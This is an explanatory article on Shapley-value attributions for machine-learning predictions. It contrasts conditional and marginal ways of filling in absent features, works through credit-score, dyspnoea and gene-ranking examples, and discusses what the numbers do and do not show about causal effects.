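# Do Shapley-value attributions describe a model or say what would happen if something were changed?

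## The calculation and the two ways to read its result

A Shapley-value attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a number. The numbers may be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference between that prediction and a reference output, usually the model's average prediction. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *Revisiting Shapley Values* (Duey, 2022, chapter *Shapley Explanations*), a master's thesis from the University of Pennsylvania, dates the rule's earliest use on single predictions to a 2009 paper by Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja. The version most people encounter is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

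People read Shapley-value attributions in two ways. A loan officer who sees a large attribution for income may conclude that income accounts for much of an applicant's score, and may also conclude that changing the income would change the score by about the amount of the attribution. The second conclusion goes well beyond the first, and judging either requires some knowledge of the calculation.

### Dividing a joint payoff

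Suppose a baker alone earns 20 euros a day at a market stall, a coffee seller alone earns 40, and the two together earn 100. If the baker arrives first, the baker adds 20 and the coffee seller adds the remaining 80. In the reverse order, the coffee seller adds 40 and the baker adds 60. Shapley's rule averages what each person adds over the two orders, so the baker receives (20 + 60)/2 = 40 and the coffee seller receives (80 + 40)/2 = 60.

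For the general case, let N be a set of n players and let v(S) be the payoff that a coalition S, any subset of N, obtains by itself. An empty coalition earns nothing. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where |S| is the number of players in S. The last bracket is what player i adds on joining S. The fraction before it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all n players line up in random order. With two players each difference has weight 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either of the others alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

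The standard argument for this rule over others is that it alone satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness (also called efficiency): the players' values sum to v(N), the payoff of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of the values in the two.

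The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list as three axioms, the first of which covers both completeness and the dummy condition. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out a short proof of uniqueness using games that pay a fixed sum when every member of some group T is present and nothing otherwise. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside T, while symmetry and completeness force an equal split inside it. Any game is a sum of such games, so additivity determines the split for every other game. The market stall's 100 euros consist of 20 that need only the baker, 40 that need only the coffee seller, and 40 that need both. Splitting the last part equally gives the baker 40 and the coffee seller 60, as before.

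### Turning a prediction into a game

In the machine-learning version, the features are the players and the payoff is the model's output for one case. The value function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in the coalition S have their actual values known or fixed. It equals the prediction f(x) when S includes every feature, and the average prediction, which serves as the baseline, when S is empty. Since the empty coalition is worth zero in Shapley's game, the quantity to divide is the prediction minus the baseline. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, write the result as f(x) = f₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where f₀ is the average prediction.

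The attributions add up to f(x) − f₀ because the intermediate values cancel. Features join the coalition one at a time, in some order, and each feature's contribution is the new expected output minus the previous one. Heskes and colleagues point out that the sum is the same for every order, and therefore for any weighted average of orders. Completeness thus constrains only the first and last values in the sequence, not the values in between, which determine how much each feature gets.

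The in-between values are difficult to define because most models cannot run on part of an input, so someone has to choose what replaces the absent features. One could train a separate model for each subset of features, but 20 features would require more than a million models. The usual method is to keep one model and average its output over substitute values. These can come from cases that share the known values, from the whole population regardless of the known values, or from the population as it would be after a real-world intervention on the known features. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, remark that representing a model as a game is "non-trivial" even though the Shapley value of a given game is provably unique.

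That remark limits what the axioms can justify. They determine how to divide a given game's payoff, but not which game to use. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ · x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. If an absent feature takes the value 0, each feature receives 1/2, because the output is 0 unless both are present. If the reference input is (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each answer is correct for its reference input. The axioms also apply to the model f only through v. A "dummy" is a feature that never changes the expected output v(S), which need not be the same as a feature the program never uses.

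An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, so with more than about 20 features, software generally estimates the answer, for instance by sampling orders at random. The sampling error is separate from the choice of v, though the two are often confused. The name "SHAP" does not identify which v was used either. Duey recommends dropping the name because writers use it for a family of methods, for one estimation procedure and for a Python package that contains several.

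### Observing a value and setting it

The ways of filling in absent features differ according to an older distinction between observing that something has a value and setting it to that value. For example, when air pressure drops, a barometer's reading falls and a storm often follows, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* entry credits to Jeffrey (1969). Observing a low reading therefore gives someone good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not, because it doesn't change the air pressure.

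Suppose storms come on 10 percent of all days and on 70 percent of the days when the reading is low. Ordinary conditional probability describes the second group of days:

P(storm | reading = low) = 0.7

To describe the finger on the needle, the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator. Writing do(reading = low) means that something from outside fixes the reading, overriding whatever normally determines it, while the rest of the system runs on as before:

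P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.1

Conditioning selects the days on which the reading happened to be low, while the do-operator sets the reading low on every day. For air pressure itself, both lead to the same forecast, provided nothing else affects both the pressure and the storm. The same distinction applies to averages. E[Y | X = x] is the mean of Y among cases where X equals x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the mean Y would have if someone set X to x in every case.

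The philosopher Woodward (2007) uses the same idea to define causation. On his account, X causes Y if X and Y would be correlated under some possible intervention on X, with no other intervention taking place. He adds that not every change in X counts as an intervention. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and brings a storm, but it does not cause the storm through the barometer, so it cannot show whether the barometer affects the storm.

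### One number, two readings

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease. For a patient aged 43, the attribution for age is −0.22. For a patient aged 53, it is zero. The doctor could put the first number into either of two sentences:

- Passive reading: "Age accounts for −0.22 of the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk."
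- Active reading: "If this patient were 53 and not 43, the predicted risk would be 0.22 higher."

The first sentence restates the calculation. It is true of any attribution that satisfies completeness, as long as "accounts for" means only "receives in this division". The second sentence is about an input that nobody has yet given to the model, a patient like this one but ten years older. It also requires a second age, which the attribution of −0.22 does not include, so the doctor had to take one from another patient. Günther and colleagues describe the inference from these two patients to a higher risk at an older age as natural but not valid in general. Whether it holds depends on the form of the model. They list the belief that such attributions reveal relationships in the real world as another common mistake.

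Choosing a value function to compute an attribution is therefore separate from deciding what the resulting number is evidence for, though researchers often do both in one step. A number computed with do-operators can still be read passively, as a share of the gap. Numbers computed by observational conditioning often receive an active reading they cannot support. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, warns that such values should not be taken for the effect of changing or masking a variable.

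The term "interventional" adds to the confusion. Many authors use it for values that fill in absent features from the whole population, regardless of the known features' values. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), this version has come to dominate recent work and the most common software packages, and part of its appeal is that it can be described as setting variables by a do-operation. Sarpong and Commey go further and give the method a fully active reading, in which it answers how the prediction would change if one forced feature i to take its baseline value. But that question is about one change to one complete case, while the formula averages what feature i adds to every possible coalition.

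Heskes and colleagues define their own "active interventional" approach more carefully. They say a feature's contribution compares the average prediction after actively setting the feature to its value with the average prediction when its value is unknown. This definition includes an intervention, but it compares a set value with an unknown one. An applicant who wonders about earning 10,000 more wants to compare the predictions for two specific incomes.

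### Claims about the program and claims about the world

An active reading is still ambiguous until it specifies what would be changed. Duey imagines a model that predicts the risk of default from the loan amount, income and savings balance. An applicant asks what would happen if she resubmitted the form with a different stated income, and what would happen if she really earned more. If she always saves a fixed part of her income, a real raise would also change her savings balance, so the two answers may differ. The first question calls for a model-level claim, about the program's input and output, while the second calls for a world-level claim, about the person the input describes.

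Some users need only explanations of the model. In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a set of slides written for US insurance regulators, Sheh covers only these and not explanations of reality, but allows that causality "with respect to the model" might be nice to have. Someone debugging a scoring program can work within that limit, but an applicant planning the next two years also needs explanations of reality.

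Duey pairs each of the two levels with each of Pearl's three kinds of question. Associative questions are about what goes with what, such as how the scores of applicants with a degree compare with those of other applicants. Interventional questions are about the result of an action, such as what the average score would be if a public programme gave everyone a degree. Counterfactual questions are about a past case, such as whether a particular applicant who has a degree and got the loan would have been refused without the degree.

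At the world level, the associative question needs only data, the interventional question also needs a causal graph (a set of assumptions about which variables affect which), and the counterfactual question needs the actual equations that link the variables. None of this extra knowledge is necessary at the model level, because the program is itself the complete set of equations and anyone with access can run it again on a different input.

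Duey concludes from this that the value function should be chosen to fit the question, whose level and kind determine how to fill in the absent features. This rule is sensible, and it explains why writers with different questions in mind have talked past each other. It determines which expectation belongs in v, but it does not show that an average over coalitions equals the effect of any single change. A user who follows the rule therefore still has to justify their interpretation of the result.

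Basu had earlier proposed a similar division into three "natures of interpretation", which a small constructed example illustrates. A model predicts dyspnoea, or shortness of breath, only for people who smoke and have cancer. It does not use X-ray results. For a person who smokes, has cancer and has a positive X-ray, the prediction is 1. The average prediction is just under 0.01, and Shapley values divide the difference of 0.9904 among the features.

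| Interpretation | Question | Smoking | Cancer | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | How is each variable associated with the prediction? | 0.1119 | 0.8516 | 0.0269 |
| Model-specific | Why did the model predict dyspnoea? | 0.3510 | 0.6394 | 0 |
| Causal | How was each variable involved in causing the prediction? | 0.3612 | 0.6292 | 0 |

Every row sums to 0.9904, so completeness doesn't favor any of them. The X-ray receives a little credit in the first row, although the program never uses it, because a positive X-ray is evidence of cancer. Smoking receives slightly more in the third row than in the second because smoking also helps to cause the cancer in Basu's network. The sizes of these differences depend on probabilities that Basu chose for illustration, but all three rows are correct Shapley values for the same person and the same prediction.

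### One applicant's credit score

A still smaller case, adapted from one that Heskes and colleagues work out in general form, brings the disagreement down to a single quantity. A lender records two features of each applicant, education X₁ and income X₂. Both are on a standardised scale, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The two go together:

E[X₂ | x₁] = 0.8 · x₁ and E[X₁ | x₂] = 0.8 · x₂

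So applicants whose education is one standard deviation above the mean have, on average, incomes 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The equations don't specify why. Education may raise income, income may pay for education, or family background may raise both, and the lender's records could look the same in each case.

The credit score is f = 10 · X₂, in points above or below the average score of 0. The application form includes education, but the formula doesn't use it. The applicant has education x₁ = 1 and income x₂ = 0.5. Her score is 5, and the attributions must divide those 5 points between education and income. Her income is above the average for all applicants but below 0.8, the typical income for people with her education.

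With two features there are four coalitions, and three of their values are already certain. With nothing known, v is the average score, 0. With both features known it is 5. With income alone known it is also 5, since the score depends on nothing else. The formula then gives

φ₁ = ½ · v({education}) and φ₂ = 5 − ½ · v({education})

The result depends on the remaining value, v({education}), which is the expected score when only her education is known or fixed. Even without an attribution, we know that her score would stay at 5 if she typed a different education into the form. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, ask whether a feature that cannot change the output when altered alone should count as an input to the function at all. A lender who thinks it should not will want v({education}) to be 0, but the average score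 of applicants with her education is 8.

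## Filling in absent features by observation

Using 8 as the value of v({education}) means filling in the applicant's missing income by observation, with the incomes of people who share her education. In general form, the rule is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a case drawn at random from the population, X_S contains its values for the features in the coalition S, and x_S contains the values of those same features for the person whose prediction is being explained. The rule averages the model's output over the cases that match the person on every feature in S, leaving the other features at whatever values those cases have. Attributions that use this rule are called conditional, or sometimes observational, Shapley values.

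### Four points for a feature the model ignores

The rule supplies the one coalition value that was still open in the applicant's case:

v({education}) = 10 · E[X₂ | X₁ = 1] = 10 · 0.8 = 8

The other three stay at 0 for nothing known, 5 for income and 5 for both features. The two orders in which the features can join then give:

| Order | Education adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 8 − 0 = 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
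| Income first | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |

Education receives 4 of the 5 points, although the scoring formula does not use it. Income receives only 1 because it is low for someone with her education, so adding it after education lowers the expected score by 3 points. An applicant with the same education and an average income would score 0, and education would receive 4 points and income −4.

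None of this breaks the dummy axiom, which concerns v and not f. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general result for a model f = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ with standardised features whose correlation is ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) · (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

With β₁ = 0, the unused feature, education, still receives ρβ₂x₁/2, which is 4 in the example. If the correlation between education and income were 0.3, the program would give the applicant the same score, but education would receive 1.5 points. A conditional Shapley value therefore depends on the population as well as the model.

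### A change in what someone should expect

The 4 points have a precise meaning in terms of passive observation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, note that v(S) is the guess at the prediction with the smallest expected squared error for someone who knows only the features in S. A clerk who knows the lender's past records but has not yet opened this applicant's file would guess that her score is 0. If the clerk learns her education first, the guess rises to 8, then falls to 5 when the clerk learns her income. If the clerk learns her income first, the guess goes straight to 5 and stays there. Averaged over the two orders, learning her education raises the guess by 4 points.

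*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, describes the attribution in much the same way, as roughly the change in the prediction "caused by the knowledge of" a feature's value. The cause here is the clerk's knowledge. Her education stays the same, so the attribution doesn't show what would happen if it were different.

These attributions also don't establish that the program uses education. Suppose a second lender scores applicants using only education, with f = 5 · X₁. This applicant again scores 5. The coalition values are now 0 for nothing known, 5 for education, 5 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 2 for income, and 5 for both. Education adds 5 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so it receives 4, and income receives 1. The applicant's attributions are identical for both lenders, although the first uses only income and the second only education.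 They match exactly only because of her particular values. Comparing several applicants' attributions would distinguish the two programs, but she has only her own.

### Proxies and indirect influence

Some auditors want to credit features that a model does not use, even though such credit may look like an error. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated environment. Changing only the entry for race would not alter such a decision, but race still influences it indirectly because zip code serves as a proxy, a feature that carries information about another.

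Adler and colleagues measure this influence by altering the other features just enough that they can no longer be used to predict the audited feature. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and record how much accuracy it loses. In one test on 6,000 artificial items, feature A was the row number, B was twice A, and C was minus A. A decision tree trained on these items used only A and classified all of them correctly. An older method, which scrambles each feature directly, lowered accuracy to 50 percent for A but left it at 100 percent for B and C. The new audit lowered it to 50 percent for A and 53 percent for both B and C, which correctly reflects that B and C contain the same information as A.

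Conditional Shapley values follow the same principle. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that adding a feature to a coalition can change the expected output if the feature helps to predict the absent ones. But Adler and colleagues measure a loss of accuracy over a whole dataset, and their numbers need not add up to a fixed total, so three copies of the same information can each show nearly the full loss. Completeness requires conditional Shapley values to divide up one prediction, so three copies would have to share a single portion of credit. An auditor who found a small attribution for race could not tell whether little racial information reached the model or many proxies had split the credit.

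A large attribution is ambiguous too. The 4 points for education would be the same whether the lender chose income as a covert substitute for education or simply because income predicts repayment. An auditor can use the number to detect an association between a sensitive feature and the score, but needs other evidence to find out how the association arose and whether it is objectionable.

### The argument from dependence

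Aas and colleagues arrive at the same value function from statistics. They criticize Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimation procedure, for drawing the absent features from the whole population regardless of the known values, even though Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation. The procedure and the definition agree when the features are statistically independent, which Aas and colleagues consider very rare in real data. For the credit applicant, the procedure would give v({education}) = 0 instead of the 8 given by the definition. Conditioning also avoids evaluating the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

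Aas and colleagues measured the error by simulating data from known distributions, which let them compare estimates with the correct conditional values. With three features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative they tried once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. With ten features that had skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and a model built from decision trees, Kernel SHAP's attributions were off by 1.182 on average, compared with 0.199 for the best of their own methods.

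These figures show that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional Shapley values poorly. The experiments were designed on the assumption that conditional values are the right thing to estimate, so they can't be evidence for it. The argument for conditional values is that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction when only the features in S are known, and someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses has no reason to accept that.

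The choice can still reverse a practical conclusion. Aas and colleagues also explained a model, trained on 12,696 cases, that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' account histories. For one of the two customers they present in detail, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. They trust their own result more because of the simulations, but nobody knows the true values in this case.

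### Mortality and leukaemia genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues defend both ways of filling in features, for different purposes, and try conditional values on real data. One dataset covered 25,535 participants in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) between 1999 and 2014. A linear model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict whether a person would die within five years. Chen and colleagues deliberately left body mass index (BMI) out of the model.

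They then computed conditional Shapley values twice for the same model, once for the four features it used and once with body mass index (BMI) added as a fifth. In the second calculation, BMI received a noticeable share of the credit, and the shares of the other features shrank. Shapley values that ignore the dependence between features gave BMI exactly zero. This repeats the education example on real data, and the interpretation is the same, that knowing someone's BMI helps to guess what the model will predict. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find features that substitute for the excluded one.

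Their other experiment concerns scientific discovery, where a model is used only to find out which features matter in nature. They took activity measurements for 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose 40 of the genes at random to be causal. They trained a model to predict an artificial "drug response", which was the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus random noise. This gave them a known answer to check against while keeping the real correlations between genes.

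The model was a Lasso regression, a linear model fitted in a way that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, which may include the causal ones. Chen and colleagues ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions over many patients. The ranking by conditional values contained more of the 40 causal genes up to each position in the list than the ranking by values that ignore dependence. This is because conditional values give some credit to genes that the Lasso dropped.

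These attributions also give credit to non-causal genes, for the same reason, whenever those genes are correlated with genes in the model. A biologist who will test the highest-ranked genes in the laboratory can accept this, since a false candidate only adds one more test, while leaving out a gene may mean missing a discovery. But a high rank is a reason to run an experiment, not evidence that altering the gene would change the response to the drug.

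Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar result. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, another linear regression, whose penalty lets correlated genes share the weight. With the Elastic Net, even attributions that ignore dependence recovered more causal genes than they had with the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop. This weakens the experiment as an argument for conditional Shapley values, because spreading credit over correlated genes was useful but a better choice of model did it just as well. The researchers concede that Elastic Nets were already more popular for this kind of work.

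### Recording a feature twice

The NHANES calculation has an awkward side. Adding BMI to the list of features changed the attributions for age and blood pressure, although neither the model nor anyone's prediction had changed. Kumar and colleagues show by formula why this happens. Let a model have features A and B, and add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. Knowing B, knowing C and knowing both then amount to the same thing:

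v({B}) = v({C}) = v({B, C}) and v({A, B}) = v({A, C}) = v({A, B, C})

With only A and B in the game, A's attribution gives equal weight to the two situations in which A can join:

φ_A = ½ · (v({A}) − v(∅)) + ½ · (v({A, B}) − v({B}))

With C included, A joins before both copies in only a third of the orders. In the rest, at least one copy is already there:

φ_A = ⅓ · (v({A}) − v(∅)) + ⅔ · (v({A, B}) − v({B}))

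Suppose the credit applicant's file contains her education twice, once in years and once in months. Income is now A, and its attribution becomes ⅓ · 5 + ⅔ · (−3) = −0.33. It was 1 before. If the file instead contains her income twice, the credit moves the other way:

| File contains | Education in total | Income in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature once | 4 | 1 |
| Education twice | 5.33 | −0.33 |
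| Income twice | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The program and her score of 5 are the same in every row, yet an ordinary reader of the second row would think her income counted against her. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem for fairness audits. If a sensitive feature has a perfect substitute that looks innocuous, an auditor who lists both features will report different numbers for the same function than an auditor who lists only one.

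One reply is to treat features that belong together as a single player, which the shapr package can do. The applicant's attributions are then 4 and 1 again, however often her education appears. The features have to be grouped before the attributions are calculated. In their 2019 paper, Aas and colleagues calculated individual attributions first and then added them up within each group, which would leave the totals at 5.33 and −0.33. Grouping is harder when features overlap without being exact copies, because someone must decide how much overlap is enough. Aas and colleagues sorted their 28 mortgage features into twelve groups by rank correlation, and say that other choices may suit other applications better.

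Frye and colleagues proposed another remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. A copy then always comes after its original, adds nothing, and receives zero. Kumar and colleagues say that the remaining attributions also return to what they were without the copy, but this is not always true. If the only rule is that the second record of education follows the first, three orders are possible, and education precedes income in two of them. If the three orders have equal weight, income still receives (−3 − 3 + 5)/3 = −0.33. The copy is sure to leave the other attributions unchanged if the causal assumptions put all the features in a single order.

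Kumar and colleagues object that the results of this remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the user supplies. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) nevertheless proposes asymmetric values as an "honest" measure of importance for data with very many features, such as genes. It derives exact formulas for two small examples to compare them with ordinary conditional values.

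The duplicate problem limits the passive reading but does not refute it. "Learning her education raises the expected score by 4 points on average" is true when the average is over the possible orders of learning her education and income, but the figure changes when a third feature is added. An attribution is therefore incomplete without the full list of features.

### Two opposite causal stories

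Rozenfeld, who works at Capital One, makes the more fundamental objection that conditioning by observation turns a correlation into a causal effect in each direction and then mixes the two. Suppose education affects income. Causal methods that put causes first then use only the order in which education precedes income, and the attributions are (8, −3). If income affects education instead, they use the reverse order, and the attributions are (0, 5). The conditional Shapley values, (4, 1), are the average of these two results. Rozenfeld sides with those who consider such conditioning a mistake and would set the model's inputs instead.

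His arithmetic is correct, but any Shapley value for two players is an average over two orders. The baker's 40 euros and the coffee seller's 60 are also such an average, and nobody would infer from them that either one causes the other. The orders describe cause and effect only if one assumes that whatever comes first in an order causes what comes later.

The clerk with the unopened file needs no such assumption. The clerk could read about education or income first, and both orders are possible in the same world, whatever the causal relation between the two features. Averaging over both orders summarizes how informative a fact is when the order isn't fixed. The objection therefore doesn't affect the passive reading, as long as that reading is about information.

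These attributions do not show what would happen if a feature were changed. For example, they do not support the claim that setting every applicant's education to one standard deviation above the mean would raise the average score by 4 points. If the entire association between education and income came from education raising income, the average score would rise by 8 points. If it came from income paying for education, or from family background raising both, the score would not rise at all. It would rise by 4 only if exactly half of the association came from education raising income, and the calculation does not check this.

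A lender could easily write "Our model gave you 4 points for your education" in a letter. This statement falls between the two readings. It describes a past prediction and makes no claim about any change, but it is false because the program gave no points for education. Rozenfeld's premise is that "explainability is about causality", because an explanation should establish how a model produced its prediction, and that is a valid objection to the lender's statement. Much of the disagreement about conditional Shapley values is about whether an explanation must describe how the program works or may describe what each feature reveals about the result.

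### Estimating the values

In the running example, a single correlation supplies every conditional average, but real data are rarely that simple. With features such as exact income, few or no past cases match a given person, so an analyst has to estimate v(S) from similar cases, for a great many coalitions. There are two broad approaches. The Monte Carlo approach models how the absent features vary given the known ones, draws many plausible values for them, and averages the model's output over those draws. The regression approach trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the features in S alone.

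By 2025 the shapr package offered both approaches, in R and Python. Jullum and colleagues list ten estimation methods in it, from assuming that features are normally distributed to using neural networks to generate the missing values. They report that almost all other packages compute only the values that ignore dependence between features. Because the best method varies with the data, they recommend comparing several by how closely each estimate of v(S) matches the model's actual output. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true attributions, but it can only rank the methods, so even the top-ranked one may be far from correct.

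An example in their paper shows how uncertain the results can be. They explain 146 predictions of daily bicycle rentals from a model with seven features, which have 128 possible coalitions. A run with 40 of these took 9.8 seconds. For one day, the attribution for temperature was −585 rentals, with a standard deviation of 419. That standard deviation covers only the error from sampling coalitions, not any error in the estimates of v(S). The package can keep adding coalitions until the sampling error is small, which in this example took 90 of the 128.

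Olsen and Christensen made the regression approach faster in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026). Training a separate model for each coalition had given the most accurate results in earlier comparisons, but it was too slow with the more powerful kinds of model. They instead used TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets, which can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the others, mainly those on models whose output changes in jumps, it was nearly as accurate as the best method and took a fraction of the time. Olsen and Christensen used few features, eight in their simulations, so that they could evaluate every coalition. The number of coalitions still doubles with each added feature.

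*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, September 2026) introduced confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole population, measured by how much knowing the feature reduces the squared error of a guess at the model's output. The intervals do not cover one person's attribution, such as an applicant's estimated 4 points for education. The mathematics is harder for individual attributions, and intervals for them would be less reliable in samples of ordinary size.

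The puzzle of the unused feature also appears at the population level in one of Gnasso's simulations. The model was f = 2X₁ + X₃, and it did not use X₂, which had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The conditional importance of X₂ was 1.28, and the method found it statistically significant in all 60 repetitions. In the version that ignores dependence, its true importance was zero. Gnasso treats the two measures as answers to different questions, which fits the results. But he also calls the conditional measure "a valid statement of model-internal feature use", which does not fit them, because the model never used X₂.

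The intervals work well when features are independent. With 500 cases, 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73 and 68 percent. In a separate test at the same correlation, adding data made coverage worse, from 76 percent with 500 cases to 46 percent with 2,000. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for such a group of features. The intervals are therefore least reliable when the choice between filling in by observation and ignoring the known values matters most, because the two methods differ most when features are strongly correlated.

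## Filling in absent features by setting the model's inputs

The other common rule ignores what the known values reveal about the absent ones. It keeps the person's own values for the features in the coalition and draws the rest from the whole population:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here X_rest is the features outside S, with values all taken from one randomly chosen case. Attributions that use this rule are called marginal Shapley values. For the credit applicant, this means setting education to 1 and running the scoring program with the incomes of all applicants, whatever their schooling. Their average income is 0, so v({education}) is 10 · 0 = 0, whereas conditioning gave 8.

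Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the rule as an approximation to conditioning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that conditioning was the wrong definition and that the rule was correct in its own right.

### Changing the form and leaving the applicant alone

Janzing and colleagues ask how much each input is responsible for the difference between one output and the average output. They treat this as a causal question about the program, with the inputs as causes and the output as the effect.

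The argument depends on distinguishing true features from inputs. A true feature is a property of the applicant, such as her actual income. An input is the number in the matching field of the program. The two normally have the same value, but they differ if someone types in a different number.

Now let someone set the inputs in S to the values x_S. This cuts the link by which those inputs copied the true features. The remaining inputs go on copying theirs, and the true features keep their usual distribution, because typing a number into a form changes nothing about any applicant. The output is therefore f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest distributed as it is in the whole population, and its average is

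E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the marginal rule. Its formula is the same whether education raises income or income pays for education, because any such influence is between the true features, before the program receives its inputs. Janzing and colleagues stress that the only causal knowledge the formula requires is that the inputs cause the output.

The effect of changing the applicant's actual education, rather than the program's input, also depends on whether education affects the other features. Janzing and colleagues first consider a case in which a hidden common cause produces all the features, as family background might produce both education and income. Changing one actual feature then leaves the others as they were, so the plain average is correct for changes to the applicant's actual features as well as for changes to the program's inputs. If education raises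 income, the plain average is still correct for changing the program's input but not for changing the applicant's actual education.

The intervention also preserves any dependence among the inputs it does not set. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies two binary features. In the data the two are always equal, and both are 1 half the time. Drawing them together gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing each separately gives 0.25, so the attributions for the input (1, 1) add up to 0.5 with joint draws and 0.75 with separate draws. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats drawing features separately as a distinct method. The analysts in its study rated that method the clearest, although it departs further from the data than the marginal rule does.

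### Nothing for education, five points for income

With v({education}) = 0, education adds 0 and income adds 5 whichever is added first, so the applicant's attributions are 0 for education and 5 for income. A letter saying that the model gave her no points for education would now be true.

The second lender, whose program f = 5 · X₁ uses only education, gives her the same score of 5. Conditional Shapley values were (4, 1) for both lenders. Marginal values are (0, 5) for the first and (5, 0) for the second, so she could use her own attributions to tell the two programs apart. The correlation between education and income doesn't affect the marginal values. Neither does a second record of her education in months, provided the program doesn't read it.

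The result follows from a general formula for linear models. Let f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and let μⱼ be the population average of feature j. Averaging a linear function over the absent features replaces each of them with its mean:

v(S) = β₀ + Σ over j in S of βⱼxⱼ + Σ over j outside S of βⱼμⱼ

When feature i joins the coalition, βᵢμᵢ becomes βᵢxᵢ and every other term stays the same. The contribution is therefore identical in every order, and so is the average over orders:

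φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

For the applicant's income this is 10 · (0.5 − 0) = 5. Lundberg and Lee give the formula for independent features, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* points out that it still holds for marginal values when the features are dependent. Its example is the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has an average of 0. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.8 and the first is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

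If a marginal attribution is not zero, the program's output must depend on that input for at least some combinations of values, but a zero attribution does not mean that the program ignores the input. For example, the first lender's program uses only income, yet an applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of 0 for income.

### Gender and heavy lifting

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that their ideas were already present, at least implicitly, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick. Datta, Sen and Zick imagined a moving company that uses software to help choose its staff. The software's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decision. A discrimination case could depend on which of the two the software uses, since the company might defend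 a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

An analyst finds that the software approves 20 percent of the women. He replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, and the number approved stays the same. When he does the same with lifting ability, the hiring of women rises by 20 percent. He concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than gender does. The random replacement matters because it breaks the correlation between the altered input and all the others.

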